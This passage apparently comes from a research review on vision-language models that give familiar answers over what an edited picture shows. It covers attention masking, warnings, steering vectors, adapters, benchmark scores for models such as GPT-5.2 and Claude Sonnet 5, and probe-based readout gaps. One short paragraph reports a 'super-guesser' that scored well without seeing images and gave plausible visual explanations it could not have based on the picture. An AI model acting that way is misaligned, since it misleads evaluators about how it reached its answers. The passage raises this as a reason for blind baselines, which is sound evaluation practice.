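Worked examples did not reliably help models count larger numbers of shapes. On drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, accuracy rose for some numbers and fell for others, including 10 and 15. This fits the earlier evidence that models may never compute an exact total for many objects, which would leave no suppressed answer for the examples to bring out. Examples can also lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B counted up to eight circles correctly 95.0% of the time without examples and 23.3% of the time with 16 examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may cause such declines.

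### Hiding the patches that identify the subject

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the expectation. They used the logit lens and a related method to label each visual token with words. They then blocked attention to the tokens with labels associated with the familiar answer, such as "peacock", while the model answered. As a control, they blocked the same number of tokens chosen at random from those that had neither these labels nor labels for the relevant evidence, such as "leg". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model was given no worked examples.

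| Task | Qwen3-VL-32B: no mask | Random mask | Subject mask | Gemma-4-31B: no mask | Random mask | Subject mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 58.8 |
| Colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 91.7 |
| Sign shape | 86.4 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 95.8 |
| Direction | 73.2 | 70.0 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| Spatial relation | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

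Masking the subject helped in all ten cases and always did better than the random mask. This is the best evidence so far that recognising the subject causes some of the errors, because the answers improve even though masking removes information.

The mask might also work by strengthening the visual evidence. Attention weights sum to 1, so blocking some tokens raises the weights of the rest. If the "peacock" tokens receive 40% of the attention and the legs 5%, blocking the "peacock" tokens raises the legs' share to 5/60, or 8.3%. Blocking random tokens that receive little attention would raise it much less. In the formula m = v − b from the section on learned expectations, the mask may raise v as well as lower b. A fairer control would block tokens that receive as much attention as the "peacock" tokens but do not identify the animal.

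The mask is a diagnostic tool and not yet a practical remedy, because it requires a description of the misleading subject for each picture.

### Warnings, reasoning and attention

Simpler interventions have smaller effects. *CounterCount* tested several of them on its edited pictures, where the 16 models averaged 49.5% and people scored 97.5%:

- A warning that some images have been altered, with an instruction to count only what is visible, raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
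- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also raised it by 4.3 points. The model could often still recognise the subject from those parts, for example a bird from the shape of its leg.
- Letting four models reason at length before answering raised their average by 3.8 points.
- Increasing attention to the counted parts raised the average of 14 open models by 3.3 points.

The attention experiment boosted the relevant patches much as Veikherman and colleagues did, but only by a factor of 2 or 3. The researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model, so even the gain of 3.3 points is somewhat inflated. Someone must also mark the relevant part of the picture in advance.

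Changes to attention have had mixed results. *V-SEAM* (2025) strengthens attention heads that support the right answer and weakens those that work against it, and reports consistent improvements for LLaVA and InstructBLIP on three sets of questions. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), nearly all the workable ways of reweighting attention left Qwen 2.5's counting accuracy close to its original level of about 20% on pictures of up to 50 objects. Reweighting attention can make a model rely more on the evidence for each object, but it does not give the model a way to add the objects up if it lacks one.

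Telling a model whether to answer from the picture or from prior knowledge also does not work reliably. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked questions that have one answer in the picture and another in general knowledge, and told the models which to give. The models often failed, whichever answer they were told to give. For example, a model shown a watermelon with a red rind and asked for the rind's usual colour may answer "red".

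Fine-tuning made the models follow these instructions more reliably. In the fine-tuned models, the team then found a single direction u, of length 1, that controls the choice. They set the state's component along it to a fixed value:

h̃ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

The middle term removes the state's component along u, and c takes one value for "follow the picture" and another for "follow prior knowledge". The same intervention also improved control in the original models, without any instruction in the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing ability to choose between the two, at least for coarse properties such as colour and count. Someone still has to choose the value of c, because the direction does not indicate when prior knowledge is wrong.

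### What training changes inside the model

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) examined what a model learns when trained to compare two pictures. Training a small adapter across all layers raised accuracy by 34.8 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 37.0 points in InternVL3.5-8B. The researchers traced part of this gain to a few "comparison heads" by copying the heads' attention weights for positions in the second picture from the trained model into the original, leaving everything else unchanged.

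In Qwen3-VL, the transplant recovered 34.5% of the gain, or about 12 points, and in two further training runs it recovered 46.6% and 51.4%. In InternVL3.5, it recovered between 21.3% and 29.5% over three runs. It recovered hardly any of the gain from adapters that had changed other heads, or only what the comparison heads copy and not where they attend. The result therefore depends on the attention patterns learned for this task.

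The inserted weights may contain part of the answer, because the trained model computed them separately for each pair of pictures. If a patch showing an ear in one picture attends strongly to the ear in the other, the weights encode that match. The original model can evidently make some use of a match that another model has found, which suggests that its own difficulty lies partly in finding the match. Fu and colleagues' experiments with trained prompts also suggested this. The all-layer adapter changed the comparison heads mainly by changing their inputs, so much of what it learned lies earlier in the network, where Gazak and colleagues' training on dot clouds was also most effective.

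Training can instead target the visual tokens. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) leaves the VLM frozen and trains an adapter that rewrites the visual tokens before the language model reads them. Each token attends to a set of learned vectors for object classes and takes information from them. The training loss has two parts:

L = L_reconstruction + L_language

The first part trains the new tokens to keep the useful information in the original ones, and the second trains them to help the frozen language model produce the right text. Because the class vectors also add knowledge from outside the picture's tokens, better answers would not be enough to show that the original tokens were in a form the language model couldn't use. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same adapter without the class vectors. Any improvement would then have to come from presenting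 the original tokens' information differently.

### Scores of newer and larger models

Newer commercial models do better on familiar pictures with one detail changed, but they still make many errors. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports the following percentages for two parts of VLMBias.

| Model | Game boards: correct | Game boards: familiar answer | Logos: correct | Logos: familiar answer |
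|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 12.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 63.8 |

GPT-5.2 still gives the familiar answer in 88% of its errors on game boards and 95% of its errors on logos, so inaccurate counting alone does not explain these errors.

*CounterCount* includes two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with their reasoning modes switched off. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on edited ones. Both commercial models did worse on edited pictures than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but in the Gemma-3 family accuracy on edited pictures fell as size increased.

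Models also gave the familiar count more often for pictures with a part removed (64% to 67%) than for pictures with a part added (22% to 36%). An added leg is visible evidence of the change, whereas a removed leg leaves only the absence of an expected part.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), showing models the original picture next to the edited one raised GPT-5's counting accuracy from 15.1% to 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 19.5% to 28.5%. Both models still got more than 70% of the counts wrong.

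### Illusions edited to reverse the answer

Researchers cannot run probes on a commercial model without access to its internal states, but they can compare its answers on matched pictures. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 classic visual illusions. In one of them, two equal circles appear to differ in size because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models often answer correctly that the two are the same size. The team then changed the pictures so that the circles differed in size, which should reverse the answer.

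They made control versions of both pictures without the surrounding pattern that causes the illusion. They also asked each question in two forms, such as "Are the two targets the same?" and "Are the two targets different?", and gave credit only if the model answered both correctly. Guessing would earn credit 25% of the time.

| Model and pictures | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
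| GPT-5, illusions | 91.72 | 4.45 | 87.27 |
| GPT-5, controls | 96.55 | 52.24 | 44.31 |
| GPT-5-Mini, illusions | 87.24 | 8.97 | 78.27 |

GPT-5 was almost always right on the original illusions and almost always wrong on the changed ones, a difference hidden by its average score of 48%. Its 4.45% accuracy on the changed illusions is far below guessing, so it must have consistently repeated the familiar answer.

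The controls show that this is partly a failure of perception. Even without the illusion pattern, GPT-5 got nearly half of the changed pictures wrong, perhaps because some changes were slight. But it scored about 48 points higher on the changed controls than on the changed illusions, which suggests that the familiar pattern made it disregard differences it could otherwise report. The pattern also adds clutter, so a stronger control would surround the targets with an equally complex but unfamiliar pattern.

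Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy on illusions by the drop on controls. The ratio is about 1.97 (87.27/44.31) for GPT-5 and 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They interpret ratios above 1 as memory overriding perception, and ratios below 1, which they found for all the Qwen models, as limits in visual processing. The second interpretation is less secure because a model that already does badly on the original illusions has little accuracy to lose, so its ratio will be low regardless of what its encoder captured.

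Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy, unlike GPT-5's, depended on how large the change was. The team describes this as competition between perception and memory. A weak visual signal would produce the same pattern as it grew strong enough to outweigh an expectation. Larger models were not reliably more consistent across the two forms of the question. Qwen3-VL gave compatible answers 88.0% of the time with 8B parameters, 84.7% with 32B and 88.4% with 235B.

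### Why better answers can leave the readout gap open

The readout gap is the difference between the accuracy of a probe on the encoder and the accuracy of the model's answers, so a higher benchmark score alone does not show that the gap has closed. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and a probe on its encoder gets 80% right. If its successor answers 60% correctly and a probe on the new encoder gets 95% right, the answers have improved by 20 points, but the gap has narrowed by only 5, from 40 to 35.

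Tools make the comparison harder still, because they can raise a model's score without improving how its language model uses the visual information it receives. A model that can crop a picture may enlarge a small object so that its encoder records it better, which corrects a representation failure. A model that can run code could have a program count the black stones on a board and return "75" as text, so it would answer correctly even if it still could not count them from its visual tokens.

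Some benchmark scores can also rise without the model using the picture. The Decoder describes a "super-guesser" that had no access to images but gave correct answers with plausible visual explanations. Testing a model without the pictures (a blind baseline) guards against this, as does using pairs of pictures with opposite answers to the same question.

Direct measurements show that at least one recent open model still has a gap. *RepProbe* (2026) asks Cosmos-Reason2 how many times an action is repeated in a video. A linear probe trained on about 1,000 clips reads the final-layer state from which the model produces its answer. Its counts were closer to the truth than the model's by 1.42 repetitions on average. The probe has the same linear form as the model's output layer, but it was trained on this task, so the usual doubts about trained probes apply.

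Most of the probe studies in the earlier sections used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Size alone need not prevent researchers from probing much larger models. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connects a small vision adapter to GLM 5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. But outside researchers can measure only the answers of commercial models, so they do not know how large the readout gap is in GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, or whether it is smaller than in earlier versions.

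Researchers could test progress directly on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, since they can read the internal states of all three. They could give each model the same edited pictures without tools, train the same kind of probe on its encoder and on its final prompt token, and compare the probe results with the model's answers for each picture. If the encoder probes improved but the share of errors with decodable evidence stayed the same, better vision would explain the higher scores. If the encoder probes stayed level and that share fell, the newer language models would be making better use of the visual information.
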